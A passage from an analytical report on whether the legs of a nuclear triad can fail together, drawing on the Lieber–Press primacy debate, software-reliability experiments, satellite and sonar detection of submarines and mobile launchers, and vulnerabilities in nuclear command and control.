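Critics of the triad doubt that anyone designed it to prevent the legs from failing together. *The End of Overkill?* (Friedman, Preble and Fay, 2013), a report for the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the triad grew out of competition between the American armed services and that the arguments for it came later. In the 1950s, the Air Force's share of the military budget rose from 33 to 45 per cent because its bombers were the main means of delivering nuclear weapons. The Navy wanted a larger role and developed Polaris, a submarine-launched missile. Admiral Ruthven Libby wanted missiles at sea to replace much of the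 bomber force, but most naval leaders avoided appearing to take over the Air Force's job. When the rivalry faded in the 1960s, the services stopped criticising each other's weapons and began defending all three legs.

Collins and Severns had similarly concluded three decades earlier that service politics shaped the triad as much as military missions did. A recollection in Glenn Kent's *Thinking About America's Defense* fits their account. Kent, an Air Force planner, advised his superiors to stop trying to bring the Polaris submarines under the Air Force's bomber command, because the other services would oppose the move strongly and emotionally. He recommended a joint planning staff instead.

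This history weakens the claim that planners carefully chose the three legs for their independence, but it doesn't show that the legs would fail together. Rivalry between the Navy and Air Force may have helped make the legs more independent, since the two services had different crews, bases and procedures, and so lacked some of the coupling factors that engineers describe. But competing services also had little reason to look for weaknesses their weapons shared.

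Friedman and colleagues have a stronger objection, which doesn't depend on the triad's origins. They argue that no enemy can destroy all American missile submarines and that the United States would have time to adjust if this changed. It could therefore rely on submarines alone, save about $20 billion a year, and build another leg only if it needed one. This argument depends on how much warning the United States would get. A slow and visible improvement in submarine detection would leave time to respond, but an enemy that found a new detection method would have every reason to hide it. The other legs are most valuable as a hedge against a hidden method, and the fact that nobody has seen one is weaker evidence that none exists, because an enemy would conceal it.

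The survival of both superpowers' forces during the Cold War also does not show that diversity worked. Lieber and Press (2016) say that a disarming strike by either side had become impossible by the mid-1960s. They mention diverse delivery systems, but attribute the near-certainty of failure to the huge number of targets and the limits of missile guidance. These might have been enough to defeat an attack even if the legs had been likely to fail together. A better test would be a force that had become much smaller and faced an enemy with accurate missiles.

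### Russia's weakened forces in 2006

Russia seemed to provide such a test after the Soviet Union collapsed. *The End of MAD?* (Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, 2006) argued that the United States was close to nuclear primacy, meaning that it could conceivably disarm Russia or China with a first strike. MAD, or mutual assured destruction, is the condition in which each side can destroy the other even after being attacked. American weapons had improved steadily, while Russia's force had deteriorated and China's had modernised very slowly.

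Lieber and Press supported their claim with a simple model of a surprise attack on Russia. They assumed that Russia's submarines were in port, its bombers were concentrated at a few bases, its mobile missiles were in their garrisons and its warning system would not give its leaders time to respond. In the model, the United States attacked 799 targets with 2,890 nuclear weapons. They found that such a strike could plausibly destroy Russia's entire long-range force.

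The links between the legs came from how Russia operated its force. A docked submarine and a garaged launcher are stationary targets at known locations, so an attacker with enough accurate warheads can destroy either one without searching the ocean or tracking trucks. A failed warning system also keeps the crews from dispersing and the silo missiles from launching. Lack of money after the Soviet collapse is a plausible common cause, since patrols, maintenance and warning satellites all cost money.

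Even so, the attack had little room for error. The model's 2,890 weapons average 3.6 per target. As a rough check, suppose that 493 targets receive four warheads each and 306 receive three, and that each warhead succeeds or fails independently. If each has a 90 per cent chance of destroying its target, an average of 0.4 targets survive, and there is a 70 per cent chance that none do. At 80 per cent, an average of about three survive, and the chance that none do falls to 4 per cent. At 70 per cent, about 12 survive, and complete success is practically impossible. So even equally exposed legs can leave some survivors if the attacker's weapons perform slightly worse than expected.

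Russian commentators reacted angrily. Safranchuk (2006), in *Beyond MAD*, reported that people in Russia considered the argument illogical, based on questionable methods and irresponsible in its effect on relations with the United States. Pavel Podvig, an expert on Russian nuclear forces, gave the most detailed reply in *Speaking of nuclear primacy* (Podvig, 2006), which answered a shorter version of the argument that Lieber and Press had published in *Foreign Affairs*.

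Podvig questioned whether the shrinking of Russia's arsenal was a sign of decay. Lieber and Press had pointed out that Russia had 58 per cent fewer long-range land-based missiles than the Soviet Union in its last days and 80 per cent fewer missile submarines. But the United States had also cut its silo missiles from 1,000 to 500 since 1990, and its missile submarines from 33 to 14. Both countries were reducing their huge Cold War arsenals. This is a good objection to using the cuts as evidence of deterioration, although a smaller force is easier to attack whatever the reason for the cuts.

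The disagreement over readiness mattered more. Lieber and Press said that Russian mobile missiles rarely patrolled. Podvig replied that outsiders knew very little about this. Some evidence suggested that up to a quarter of the launchers should be in the field in normal peacetime operations. The real share might have been lower by 2006, but he thought it was a stretch to assume it was zero. Lieber and Press answered in the comments that a few experts had told them that at times apparently no launcher was on patrol, but they conceded that there was little solid evidence.

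An attacker that can choose when to strike cares more about a force's least ready days than about its average readiness. Suppose that all the submarines are in port on half the days of the year and all the mobile launchers are in garrison on a third. If the schedules are independent, both legs are at home on about 60 days a year, and an attacker that can observe them could wait for such a day. If a lack of fuel or money keeps both at home at the same time, the number could reach about 120. If the navy and the missile forces coordinate their patrols so that one leg is always out when the other is not, there are no such days, even though average readiness is the same.

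Podvig also disputed the idea that Russia's warning system would miss the attack. The system had a gap in its radar coverage to the east, but only missiles on carefully chosen paths to a limited set of targets could pass through it undetected. Missiles fired from the Pacific could not reach every target in a first strike. The attacker would therefore face a dilemma much like the one the Scowcroft Commission described. Attacking only through the gap would leave some targets untouched, but if the attacker struck the rest by other routes, Russia might see the missiles coming.

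His broadest objection was to the scenario of an attack without warning. Soviet and Russian planners had always expected a period of tension first, with time to disperse their forces. Three more critics debated Lieber and Press in an exchange of letters, *The Short Shadow of U.S. Primacy?* (Lantis, Sauer and colleagues, 2007). One of them, James Wirtz of the Naval Postgraduate School, developed the same point about timing. He argued that an attacker might have the opportunity for a disarming strike in peacetime, but no political reason to take the risk. A crisis might provide a reason, but by then both sides would probably have raised their alert and removed the opportunity.

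Wirtz thought that Lieber and Press's assumptions determined their result. They assumed that the attacker could prepare its nuclear forces without Russia noticing, and that Russia could not launch before the first warheads landed. He also observed that the imagined attack seemed to last several days and spared Russia's command facilities, which might give the survivors time to organise some retaliation. He added that if Russia had the same advantages against an unprepared United States, only the American submarines at sea would survive. The two outcomes differ because the United States kept some of its submarines at sea in peacetime, while the model assumed that Russia did not.

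Lieber and Press had never claimed that the attack would work against a prepared enemy. They wrote in the original article that a strike on an alerted Russian arsenal "would still likely fail". Their critics disagreed with them about how likely and how important the unprepared case was. The two sides were closer on dependence than their tone suggests. Readiness makes the legs more likely to survive or fail together. A force at low readiness can lose several legs for the same reason, and an alert can save several by sending submarines to sea and launchers out of their garrisons.

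Russia's later recovery supports the view that the weakness was reversible. In their reply to the letters, Lieber and Press reported that Vladimir Putin had promised more defence spending to check American primacy and that other officials wanted to build new missiles faster. Podvig thought Russia might have as few as 150 land-based missiles by the end of the decade or later, about half of them mobile. The Nuclear Notebook now counts 324, well over half of them mobile. By this measure, Russia has done better than Lieber and Press expected when they predicted that the balance would keep moving in America's favour. But a state that takes several years to notice a common weakness is safe only if nobody exploits it in the meantime.

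### Tracking Soviet submarines during the Cold War

Russia in 2006 shows that different legs can weaken together, but there is also evidence from the Cold War that one leg can become vulnerable without the others. *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, by Austin Long and Brendan Rittenhouse Green (2015), argues that the United States became much better at tracking Soviet missile submarines than most scholars had believed. Their evidence challenges the assumption that a submarine at sea is almost automatically safe.

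American success at sea did not bring the same success against Soviet silos. In 1983, the Scowcroft Commission credited the United States with an advantage in anti-submarine warfare, but said that American land-based missiles could seriously threaten only a small share of the Soviet Union's many hardened targets, which included its silos. The Soviet Union had more than 5,000 warheads on land-based missiles and almost 2,000 on submarines, so most of these warheads would have survived even if the United States had sunk every Soviet submarine.

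The Soviet Union had the opposite pattern of success. The Commission thought the Soviets could probably destroy almost all of the 1,047 American silos with only part of their land-based force, but that American submarines would remain highly survivable for a long time. Friedman and colleagues argue that the case for the triad exaggerated the Soviet threat, so the estimate for the silos may be too high. But if both estimates are roughly right, each superpower had made great progress against one of the other's legs and much less against another, as the separate-breakthroughs view would predict. Missile guidance and submarine detection developed at different speeds in the two countries.

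Long and Green also describe considerable American progress in tracking mobile missiles, which complicates this picture. Submarines and mobile launchers both depend on concealment, so they may have more in common with each other than either has with a silo. The evidence shows that an attacker can defeat one leg's defences without defeating another's, but two rival states and a handful of weapon types are too small a sample to show how often this happens.

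### Separate programs with the same mistakes

Engineers have tested more directly whether separate design produces independent failures. In the 1970s and 1980s, some hoped to make software safer by having several teams write the same program separately. The programs would run side by side, and a computer would accept the majority's answer. If the programs failed independently, a majority would very rarely be wrong at once.

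In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a program that would decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students separately wrote 27 programs. Knight and Leveson accepted each program only after it passed 200 tests, then ran all 27 on a million random inputs.

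The programs were individually reliable, failing on an average of about 0.07 per cent of the inputs. If they had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, about ten times as many. On two inputs, eight of the 27 programs failed together. Some shared failures came from awkward geometrical cases that several students had handled incorrectly, often through different mistakes in their code.

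Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published an explanation for this kind of result in 1985. They pointed out that some inputs are harder than others. Let θ be the chance that a randomly chosen program fails on a given input, and let *q* be the average of θ over all inputs. If two teams work independently, the chance that both their programs fail on a random input is:

P(both fail) = *q*² + variance of θ

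Unless every input is equally difficult, the variance is positive and the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, even if the teams never influence each other. Suppose that programs never fail on 90 per cent of inputs and have a 10 per cent chance of failing on each of the rest. A typical program then fails 1 per cent of the time. If failures were independent, two programs would fail together 0.01 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 0.1 per cent.

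For a triad, the situation in which the attack comes corresponds to an input, and the fall of a leg corresponds to a program's failure. A peacetime attack without warning is a hard case for unloaded bombers, docked submarines and garaged launchers alike, so the legs can fall together more often than their average odds suggest. Knight and Leveson also chose their inputs at random, whereas an enemy would not choose the situation for an attack at random.

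The analogy has a limit. The students all received the same specification, whereas the designers of a submarine and a bomber solve different problems. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller (1989) extended Eckhardt and Lee's model to programs developed by different methods, for which different inputs may be difficult. The formula for two such programs is:

P(both fail) = *q*₁*q*₂ + covariance of θ₁ and θ₂

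The covariance measures whether the inputs that are hard for one program also tend to be hard for the other. If they do, the programs fail together more often than independence predicts, but if the inputs that defeat one are easy for the other, the covariance is negative and they fail together less often. The Scowcroft Commission's two schedules are an example of negative covariance, because the schedule that was worst for the alert bombers gave the silos more time to launch.

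Designing the legs differently can make them fail independently, or even protect each other, but only to the extent that different situations defeat them. The Russian case suggests that peacetime habits matter as much as hardware. A state that keeps all its submarines in port and all its launchers in garrison would gain little independence by adding another kind of missile to the same bases. It would gain more by always keeping some submarines at sea, especially when the launchers are in garrison.

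## Whether one sensing network could expose several legs

Submarines at sea and mobile launchers in the field survive by hiding, so a sensor network that could find both would threaten two parts of a nuclear force at once. It would be a common cause, like the shared breakthrough in the earlier example.

Pimpale makes this claim most directly. He expects a large constellation of synthetic aperture radar (SAR) satellites to detect submarines by the wakes they leave on the sea surface, and writes that the "exact same SAR constellation" could locate mobile launchers. A SAR satellite sends out radio pulses as it moves along its orbit and combines the echoes into a picture as sharp as a much larger antenna would produce, even at night and through cloud. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of such a constellation in 2028.

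AI strengthens the case. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale argues that most of the remaining work on finding submarines is software for cleaning up weak signals, merging data from different sensors and steering underwater drones. He thinks a state with a large enough lead in AI could build the whole search system in two to four years, before its rival could redesign its submarines. The attacker might even disguise the system by building it into a satellite network like Starlink. Starlink satellites already cover most of the world and can receive faint signals, but they lack a powerful radar transmitter. Their operator could add one to the next generation, or another source could send the radar pulses.

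The claim applies only to some attacks. The United States has no mobile land-based launchers, so an attacker searching for hidden American missiles would only have to search under the sea. Pimpale expects that in a surprise attack on Russia or China, the mobile launchers would be in their garrisons, at known locations. One network would have to search land and sea together only if Russia or China had already raised its alert and dispersed its forces.

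### From a signal to a target

Before an attacker can strike a hidden weapon, the weapon must give off or reflect a signal, a sensor must collect it, an analyst or computer must recognise it, and the attacker must track the weapon until the strike arrives. Land and sea searches overlap more in some of these steps than in others.

| Step | Mobile launchers | Submarines at sea | Shared |
|---|---|---|---|
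| Signal | Radar echo or visible image of a large truck | Sound, faint wake, magnetic disturbance, reflected laser light | Almost nothing |
| Collection | Mostly satellites | Mostly sonar, perhaps with help from satellites | Satellites and data links |
| Recognition | Telling launchers from other trucks and decoys | Telling submarines from ocean noise and decoys | Computers and some methods |
| Tracking | Frequent images from above | Submarines or drones that follow underwater | Centres that combine the data |

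A launcher is a large metal vehicle that reflects radar well, and even commercial satellites can now image moving trucks. But radar barely penetrates seawater, so a satellite can detect a submerged submarine with radar only if the submarine has disturbed the surface above it.

A moving submarine leaves turbulence and internal waves, which travel between layers of water of different density, and these disturbances can reach the surface some distance behind it. Stefanick (2025), in *Undersea nuclear forces*, reviewed the public research on whether radar can detect these effects, which the United States and the Soviet Union both began studying in the 1970s. Radar can detect them in some conditions, but Chinese simulations that he cites show the chance of detection falling sharply when the submarine moves slowly or deeply, or when the wind is strong. Missile submarines can patrol slowly and deeply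 because they only have to stay hidden. Stefanick found no evidence that satellite radar could detect such a submarine reliably without also producing many false alarms. Even Pimpale says that using radar to pick out launchers rests on "much more solid ground" than using it to find submarines.

Lidar, which uses laser pulses instead of radio pulses, can detect objects a short way below the sea surface. *Non Acoustic Submarine Detection*, a primer from the Washington research institute CSIS, puts its current limit at a depth of 200 metres, though some people expect it to reach 500. Cloud and sea ice block it. Stefanick also estimates the power a satellite lidar would need. A satellite in low orbit travels about 7,000 metres a second, so it would have to send about 2,000 pulses a second to hit an object ten metres across three times. At one joule per pulse, that requires a two-kilowatt laser,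 which has a fifth of the power he gives as the minimum for a laser weapon.

Such a beam would also need about 50 days to search a patrol area of three million square kilometres if it swept lines 100 metres apart. At that spacing, it would miss some submarines lying parallel to its path. More satellites would shorten the search, but each would need its own powerful laser, and none would help find a truck under cloud.

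Magnetic sensors have a much shorter range. Stefanick puts the usual range for detecting a submarine's effect on the Earth's magnetic field at about a kilometre, and some people claim six kilometres for new quantum sensors. The effect weakens with the cube of distance, so detecting a submarine from a satellite 500 kilometres up would take a sensor almost 600,000 times as sensitive as one with a six-kilometre range. Magnetic sensors must therefore fly low or go underwater. A better sensor would also have to distinguish the submarine from natural changes in the field. *Assessing Quantum Magnetometry as an Emerging Detection Modality for Strategic Anti-Submarine Warfare*, an MIT thesis, gives this as one reason to doubt that quantum sensors will upset nuclear deterrence.

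That leaves sound as the main way to find submarines. Passive sonar picks up noise from the submarine, and its range varies widely. Stefanick reports a Chinese naval study of the Miyako Strait, a passage about 250 kilometres wide between Japanese islands. The study estimated that a large American array on the seabed could detect a slow submarine from 5 to 63 kilometres away. For an array towed behind a ship, the estimate was 1 to 6 kilometres. Active sonar sends out pulses and picks up their echoes, so it can find even a silent submarine, but the pulses reveal the searcher from far away.

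The newest published assessment, *Seeing Through 'Transparent Oceans'* (Sanchez 2026), examined quantum sensors, satellites, AI applied to passive sonar and other advanced acoustic methods. It found that only AI applied to passive sonar could improve submarine detection, and called the advance evolutionary. If Sanchez is right, the most promising advance against submarines is better listening, which would not help an attacker find truck-mounted missiles.

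A more exotic breakthrough could also expose only one leg. Pimpale mentions detectors for neutrinos, which submarine reactors emit and no shield can stop. Existing detectors are far too large or too weak, and he calls some of the ideas for shrinking them speculative. A working detector might expose every nuclear-powered submarine, but it would not find diesel missile trucks, which have no reactor.

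### Collecting and recognising the signals

Land and sea searches overlap most in how they collect data. Satellites in low orbit pass over oceans as well as roads, so a state that buys them for one search gets some coverage for the other. But if power or data links limit how long each satellite can operate its radar, more time spent on the sea leaves less for the land.

In their 2017 article *The New Era of Counterforce*, Lieber and Press argued that better sensors were making nuclear forces easier to find. According to *A Stable Nuclear Future?* (2019), they assumed that satellites would pass over the roads every 24 minutes and that drones and other aircraft would watch from longer range. They thought this would be enough to track launchers even if crews used concealment and deception. *A Stable Nuclear Future?* replies that the difficulty is scale, because an attacker has to find and follow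 every launcher in time.

The gap between satellite passes matters a great deal on land. A launcher driving at 40 kilometres an hour can travel 16 kilometres in 24 minutes, which puts it anywhere in a circle of about 800 square kilometres, although the roads rule out most of that area. With a pass every two minutes, the circle shrinks to about six square kilometres. More satellites therefore help greatly against launchers, whose signal is already clear, but much less against submarines, because even a hundred passes reveal nothing if the submarine leaves no visible wake.

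Pimpale reports that Lieber and Press relied on different technology for submarines, pointing to better acoustic sensors, underwater drones and the analysis of very large amounts of data, but did not examine the effect of each in depth. Only the data analysis would clearly help on land as well. They argue that several kinds of sensor are improving at once, not that one network would find targets both at sea and on land.

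Recognition is also a different problem in each search. On land, a computer has to distinguish launchers from other large trucks. The American E-8 JSTARS radar aircraft could already distinguish tanks from trucks, and Pimpale expects the satellites that replace it to do at least as well. At sea, the computer has to determine whether a faint pattern is a submarine at all. If it is too sensitive, noise triggers constant false alarms, but lowering the sensitivity makes it miss real submarines.

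False alarms are a bigger problem when targets are rare. Suppose satellites search three million square kilometres of sea, divided into squares one kilometre wide, for five submarines. If one empty square in 10,000 triggers a false alarm, each pass produces 300. Even a rate of one in a million would produce 180 false alarms a day if the satellites passed every 24 minutes.

AI could reduce both kinds of error, and the two searches could share computers, engineers and some techniques for combining data. But training a program to recognise trucks in radar images would do little to help it recognise the sound of a submarine. Success in one search would be good evidence about the other only if it came from a more general ability, which the section on superhuman AI discusses.

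### Following a submarine after finding it

Pimpale accepts that satellites could reveal a submarine's position only temporarily. The attacker would need underwater drones to follow it consistently. An attacker that relied mainly on satellites to find land-based weapons would therefore need a second, separate system at sea.

Stefanick shows how hard it would be even to find the submarines with today's methods. He imagines ten American attack submarines searching for five Russian or Chinese missile submarines in three million square kilometres of coastal sea. He makes the task unrealistically easy by assuming that the Americans know which fifth of the area each target is in, detect everything within ten kilometres, have no false alarms and face no interference. If the targets stay still, the search takes 63 days. If they move, a target can drift into water that the hunters have already searched,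 and finding each one with 95 per cent probability takes about 180 days.

The formula for a random search of this kind is:

P(found by day *t*) = 1 − e^(−*t*/63)

After 30 days, each submarine has about a 38 per cent chance of having been found. If the five searches are independent, there is less than a 1 per cent chance that the Americans have found all five, and they would still have to follow each one until the attack. Even without locating the submarines exactly, satellites could cut the 180 days to about 18 by narrowing each search area to a tenth of its size. This is the most plausible way for shared satellites to threaten submarines, but it requires the submarines to leave some sign that satellites can detect.

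The hunters would also be at risk. Russia and China keep their missile submarines in bastions, areas of sea near their own coasts that their ships, aircraft and underwater sensors can protect. Stefanick models the contest as two random searches, with the hunter looking for the submarine and the defender looking for the hunter. If the defender's search works three times as fast, the defender has a 75 per cent chance of finding the hunter first. A missile submarine that suspects it is being followed can also lead its pursuer past friendly sensors.

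American submarines patrol a much larger area, and few of them need protection of this kind. Stefanick calculates that drones following them across ten million square kilometres would need to be about ten kilometres apart, so that one could hand over to the next before its power ran out. That would take about 100,000 drones on station, with many more in transit or under repair. If the drones could communicate over 50 kilometres, 4,000 would be enough, but a signal that carries that far underwater would also be easier for the submarine to hear.

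The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* is more hopeful about drones. It argues that AI could eventually coordinate swarms of them to find and follow missile submarines, and that a drone could surface to transmit what it had found. It says that sending data in real time from deep water remains a distant goal. None of these problems affects tracking a truck, because satellites can watch it from above without having to hide or refuel nearby.

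### How defenders could hide from the network

Most of the defender's options protect only one leg. In *Tracking mobile missiles*, MacDonald (2025) discusses several problems with using radar satellites against mobile launchers, and Pimpale summarises them. Radar satellites look sideways, so launchers can hide in the radar shadows of mountains. Crews can also wait to move until the gaps between passes. Pimpale says radar satellites now pass over a given region about once every half hour, which leaves time to drive between shelters, but continuous coverage would close those gaps. An attacker could also launch dummy satellites to make crews hide more often.

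Crews could respond to continuous coverage by driving through tunnels of metal netting. Mesh that is fine enough blocks radar the way the mesh in a microwave oven's door blocks microwaves. Pimpale thinks a defender could cover a few hundred miles of remote road within months. Cameras could see through the mesh, so the defender would have to add opaque cloth. The attacker might then use lasers that detect exhaust gas, and the defender might seal the tunnels or run electric launchers inside them.

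Pimpale expects this contest to leave the defender with an expensive, fixed network of shelters, like those the United States considered for its MX missile and then abandoned. Mobile launchers would lose much of their original advantage. But an attacker still wouldn't know which part of a covered road to hit, and it would learn nothing from the contest about where the submarines were.

Submarines can weaken their wakes by going deeper and slower. Russia has also designed an underwater drone, the Surrogat, that can imitate a submarine and has an advertised range of 1,400 kilometres, according to Stefanick. A fake truck has to fool radar or cameras, while a fake submarine has to fool sonar, so an attacker that learned to recognise one would still have to learn to recognise the other.

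A transmitter on the ground or at sea can jam a satellite's radar by drowning it out or creating false echoes. If the searches for launchers and submarines use the same radar, jamming could disrupt both. But a jammer mainly protects the area around it, and its signal reveals its location. Creating false echoes also requires precise information about the satellite's position. A defender could therefore jam the search for its launchers without disrupting the search for its submarines.

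An attack on the satellites themselves would disrupt both searches at once. In 1962 the United States exploded a 1.4-megaton warhead in space in a test called Starfish Prime. The test damaged at least eight of the 24 satellites that were in orbit then or were launched in the following weeks, according to *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with active interrogation* (2026). The same paper says that one explosion today would immediately affect about 20 per cent of the low-orbit region, and that trapped electrons could go on damaging satellites for months or years. *Verification of the Outer Space Treaty with Cosmic Protons* (2025) makes the stronger claim that a nuclear anti-satellite weapon would destroy most satellites in low orbit. The claims may differ because the stronger one includes the slower damage. The timing matters because an attacker might strike before most of its satellites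 had failed.

Radiation from a nuclear weapon used in space to blind the attacker's satellites would also damage the defender's own, and using one during a crisis could provoke the attack the defender fears. But when the attacker relies on the same satellites to find both launchers and submarines, blinding them can protect both legs at once. Losing the satellites would hurt the search for launchers more, because the search for submarines can continue with sonar.

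### Deception and the limits of computing

In *Deterrence under Uncertainty* (2023), Edward Geist of the RAND Corporation gives two general reasons to doubt that AI will make everything visible. One is that AI also improves deception. The other is that some search problems may be computationally intractable, meaning the computing they require grows so quickly with their size that faster machines barely help.

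The argument about deception is convincing when the two sides have similar technology. Stefanick expects Western, Russian and Chinese sensors to improve roughly in parallel, and he thinks defenders will benefit first because they can install new equipment near their own coasts. Some deception also needs very little AI. A decoy can play a recording of a real submarine, and in shallow water the sound loses many of the details that would expose the decoy. On land, if China matched each of its 132 long-range mobile launchers with one decoy that an attacker couldn't tell from a real launcher, the attacker would have to track and hit 264 targets.

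In Pimpale's scenario, by contrast, one side has a large lead in AI. He argues that the leader could answer each countermeasure faster than the defender could invent the next. That would weaken Geist's argument for any deception that depends on good software, such as imitating a crew's behaviour, but it matters less for netting or moving more slowly. The disagreement depends partly on how large a lead is possible and partly on how much of the defender's deception relies on simple physical barriers.

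Geist's point about computing needs more qualification. Suppose satellites record 20 contacts on one pass and 20 on the next. There are more than two billion billion ways to pair them, but computers can find the best set of pairs quickly without trying them all. With three or more passes the problem is much harder, and no known fast method always finds the best answer. Approximate methods may still work well, since a problem that is hard in the worst case may be manageable in practice, but an attacker that needs to find every weapon can tolerate fewer errors than a navy protecting its ships.

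Poor data may limit tracking more than computing power does. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that a tracking system can fail even with unlimited computing power once false alarms become too dense. The system then joins unrelated contacts into convincing tracks of nonexistent submarines. Better algorithms cannot recover information that the sensors never collected, although better sensors could ease the limit.

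This limit affects submarines more than launchers. If satellites watch a road every ten seconds, a truck moving at 40 kilometres an hour travels only about 110 metres between pictures, so a computer can usually tell which truck is which. A submarine may disappear for hours or days. Decoys and tunnels can create the same uncertainty on land, but there the attacker starts with a better signal. Exposing every leg at once is therefore harder for both of the reasons Geist gives, but the legs are not equally safe.

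Forecasts for submarines still differ. Stefanick expects them to remain reliable for at least the next 20 years, and Sanchez thinks a threat in the coming decades is highly unlikely. Cote (2019) notes that people have feared transparent oceans before and considers the present fears unfounded, at least for American submarines. But *Transparent Oceans?*, an Australian National University study that looks ahead to the 2050s, warns in its subtitle that the task of avoiding detection "may be insuperable". Its longer horizon explains part of the disagreement. Pimpale's forecast of two to four years is much more aggressive, but he counts only from the point when one state has a sufficient lead in AI.

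### Which legs sensing really links

A simple model separates the shared part of the search from the rest. Let *s* be the chance that the satellites and data links work. If they do, let *a* be the chance that the attacker finds all the launchers, and *b* the chance that it finds all the submarines. Suppose that neither search can succeed without the satellites, and that the remaining parts of the two searches are independent. Then:

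P(attacker finds both) = *s* × *a* × *b*

An analyst who multiplied the separate chances of finding launchers and submarines would count *s* twice, so the true chance of finding both is 1/*s* times the analyst's result. The table gives the satellites a 50 per cent chance of working and the rest of the land search an 80 per cent chance.

| Rest of the sea search | Finds launchers | Finds submarines | Product | Finds both |
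|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40% | 40% | 16% | 32% |
| 5% | 40% | 2.5% | 1% | 2% |

The shared satellites double the chance of finding both in each case, but in the second it is still only 2 per cent.

In the model, a reliable shared network also creates little dependence. If the satellites have a 90 per cent chance of working, the true probability of success against both legs is only 1.1 times the product of the separate probabilities. Pimpale believes a state could already build a constellation able to track trucks across a whole country, so most of the uncertainty about finding submarines comes from sources other than the satellites. A defender that can attack the satellites lowers the chance of finding either leg but makes the outcomes more dependent, because both searches may fail together.

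Sensing therefore links mobile launchers only weakly to submarines on deep patrol. The link is probably stronger in Russia's and China's bastions, where shallow water can make wakes easier to see. It is stronger still for submarines in port or on the surface, because ordinary satellite images can show them as well as the launchers. Bombers scattered to other airfields and parked in the open are visible to the same satellites, so better coverage from space would threaten both bombers and launchers unless the defender hid the aircraft in shelters.

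Better searching adds little against silos, whose positions are already known. Satellites might help indirectly by showing which of China's new silos contain missiles, or by locating mobile launchers more precisely and so freeing warheads for use against silos. Neither would help unless the attacker could also hit the silos before their missiles were launched.

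## Whether an attack on command networks could silence every leg

No leg of a triad normally fires without orders. This shared dependence on command links the legs more strongly than shared satellites do, since satellites create only a weak link between mobile launchers and submarines on deep patrol. In the United States only the president can authorise the use of nuclear weapons, so an attacker that cut the president off from the forces might stop bombers, silo-based missiles and submarines from retaliating without destroying any of them. This makes nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) the most direct common cause of failure in a triad. The danger depends on which parts of the network the legs share and on what crews would do if no order came.

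### What the legs share

The American nuclear command, control and communications system (NC3) consists of more than 150 smaller systems, according to Lalwani in the 80,000 Hours interview. *On the Precipice* (Hays 2026) describes the main ones. Satellites and radars detect an attack, command posts help the president decide how to respond, and several kinds of radio link carry the order to the forces.

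| Stage | Shared between legs | Separate or duplicated |
|---|---|---|
| Warning | Satellites and radars that alert bomber and silo crews | Submarines at sea need no warning to survive |
| Decision | The president and any successor | Airborne officers who can take over if ground posts fail |
| Orders | Communications satellites, some transmitters and relay aircraft | Dedicated submarine radio and hardwired links on land |

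The need for attack warning links bombers and silo missiles more closely than it links either to submarines. *Strategic Command, Control, and Communications*, a study for the Congressional Budget Office (Hamre, Davison and Tarpgaard 1981), pointed out that only bombers had traditionally needed warning to survive. Once Soviet missiles became accurate enough to threaten silos, some people proposed launching the silo missiles on warning of an attack, which would make them depend on the same sensors as the bombers.

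The United States requires two different kinds of sensor, such as infrared satellites and ground radars, to confirm an attack. This guards against false alarms like those of 1979 and 1980, when a training tape and a faulty computer chip produced warnings of Soviet attacks. But it also makes a real attack more likely to go unconfirmed. If each sensor independently has a 95 per cent chance of detecting a real attack, at least one will detect it 99.75 per cent of the time, but both will do so only 90 per cent of the time.

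The people who give the orders have several layers of protection. The Pentagon's command centre has alternates inside mountains. Lalwani said that some command bunkers are about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. If the American ground posts fail, a senior officer aboard a command aircraft can direct nuclear operations under classified procedures. But Hays warns that many important sites are clustered around Washington and Colorado Springs, where one attack or disaster could affect several.

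In 1981, the Air Force and the Navy flew different types of aircraft for airborne command and for relaying orders to submarines. Today the E-6B does both jobs and can also send launch commands to silo missiles. Hays credits it with eliminating single points of failure, but the silos and the submarines now share it as a backup.

Suppose, for illustration, that an attack has a 40 per cent chance of disabling central command, and that each leg then has its own backup with an independent 50 per cent chance of delivering an order. Each leg is silent in 20 per cent of attacks, and all three are silent in 5 per cent. Multiplying the three 20 per cent chances would give only 0.8 per cent, because it ignores that all three legs lose central command at once. If the silos and submarines shared one backup and the bombers kept their own, the chance that all three are silent would rise to 10 per cent.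 With no backups, it would be 40 per cent.

Adding a channel that several legs share doesn't make total silence more likely unless it replaces separate ones. In 1981, eight large transmitters served both submarines and missile launch centres. One improvement that Hamre and colleagues considered was to give bombers receivers for the same very low frequencies. The bombers would then have shared a channel with the other two legs, but they would also have had one more way to receive an order.

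### The fear of decapitation

Decapitation means killing a state's leaders, or cutting them off from their forces, so that they cannot order retaliation. The political scientist John Steinbruner warned of this danger in his article *Nuclear Decapitation* (1981).

In a study published the same year, Hamre and colleagues quoted a Pentagon official who had called the command system "perhaps the weakest link in our strategic forces today". They counted 39 targets, one of them an aircraft: 13 radar sites for detecting missiles, three national command centres, 15 posts for senior commanders and the eight large transmitters. By comparison, the United States had more than 1,000 missile silos. They also expected the government to spend over $130 billion on nuclear forces in the next five years and less than $10 billion on the systems that controlled them.

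Yet they concluded that, after recent improvements, the system could apparently support a prompt and massive response to a Soviet attack. The two judgements are compatible because they concern different tasks. A new American doctrine required commanders to control a nuclear war that might last for weeks or months, choosing their responses as it went. Massive retaliation requires only that one short order reach enough of the forces. Much of the alarm in 1981 was about the harder task of controlling a long war, which a state doesn't need to be able to do to deter a disarming strike.

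Hamre and colleagues' reassuring conclusion covers only the equipment, though. They deliberately did not consider whether the president or a successor would survive a decapitation strike to give the order.

In *The Three-Body Problem*, a report for the Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, Edelman (2026) describes how American leaders tried to close that gap. In March 1982, President Reagan watched an exercise in which simulated Soviet strikes covered a map of the United States. His staff then planned to send several teams to secret locations in a crisis, each built around a cabinet member who could succeed him. An attacker would have to find every team, so the plan protected the presidency much as a triad protects the weapons. Leaders lost interest in command systems when the Cold War ended, and Edelman finds that their attention had always risen when new Soviet weapons appeared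 and faded afterward.

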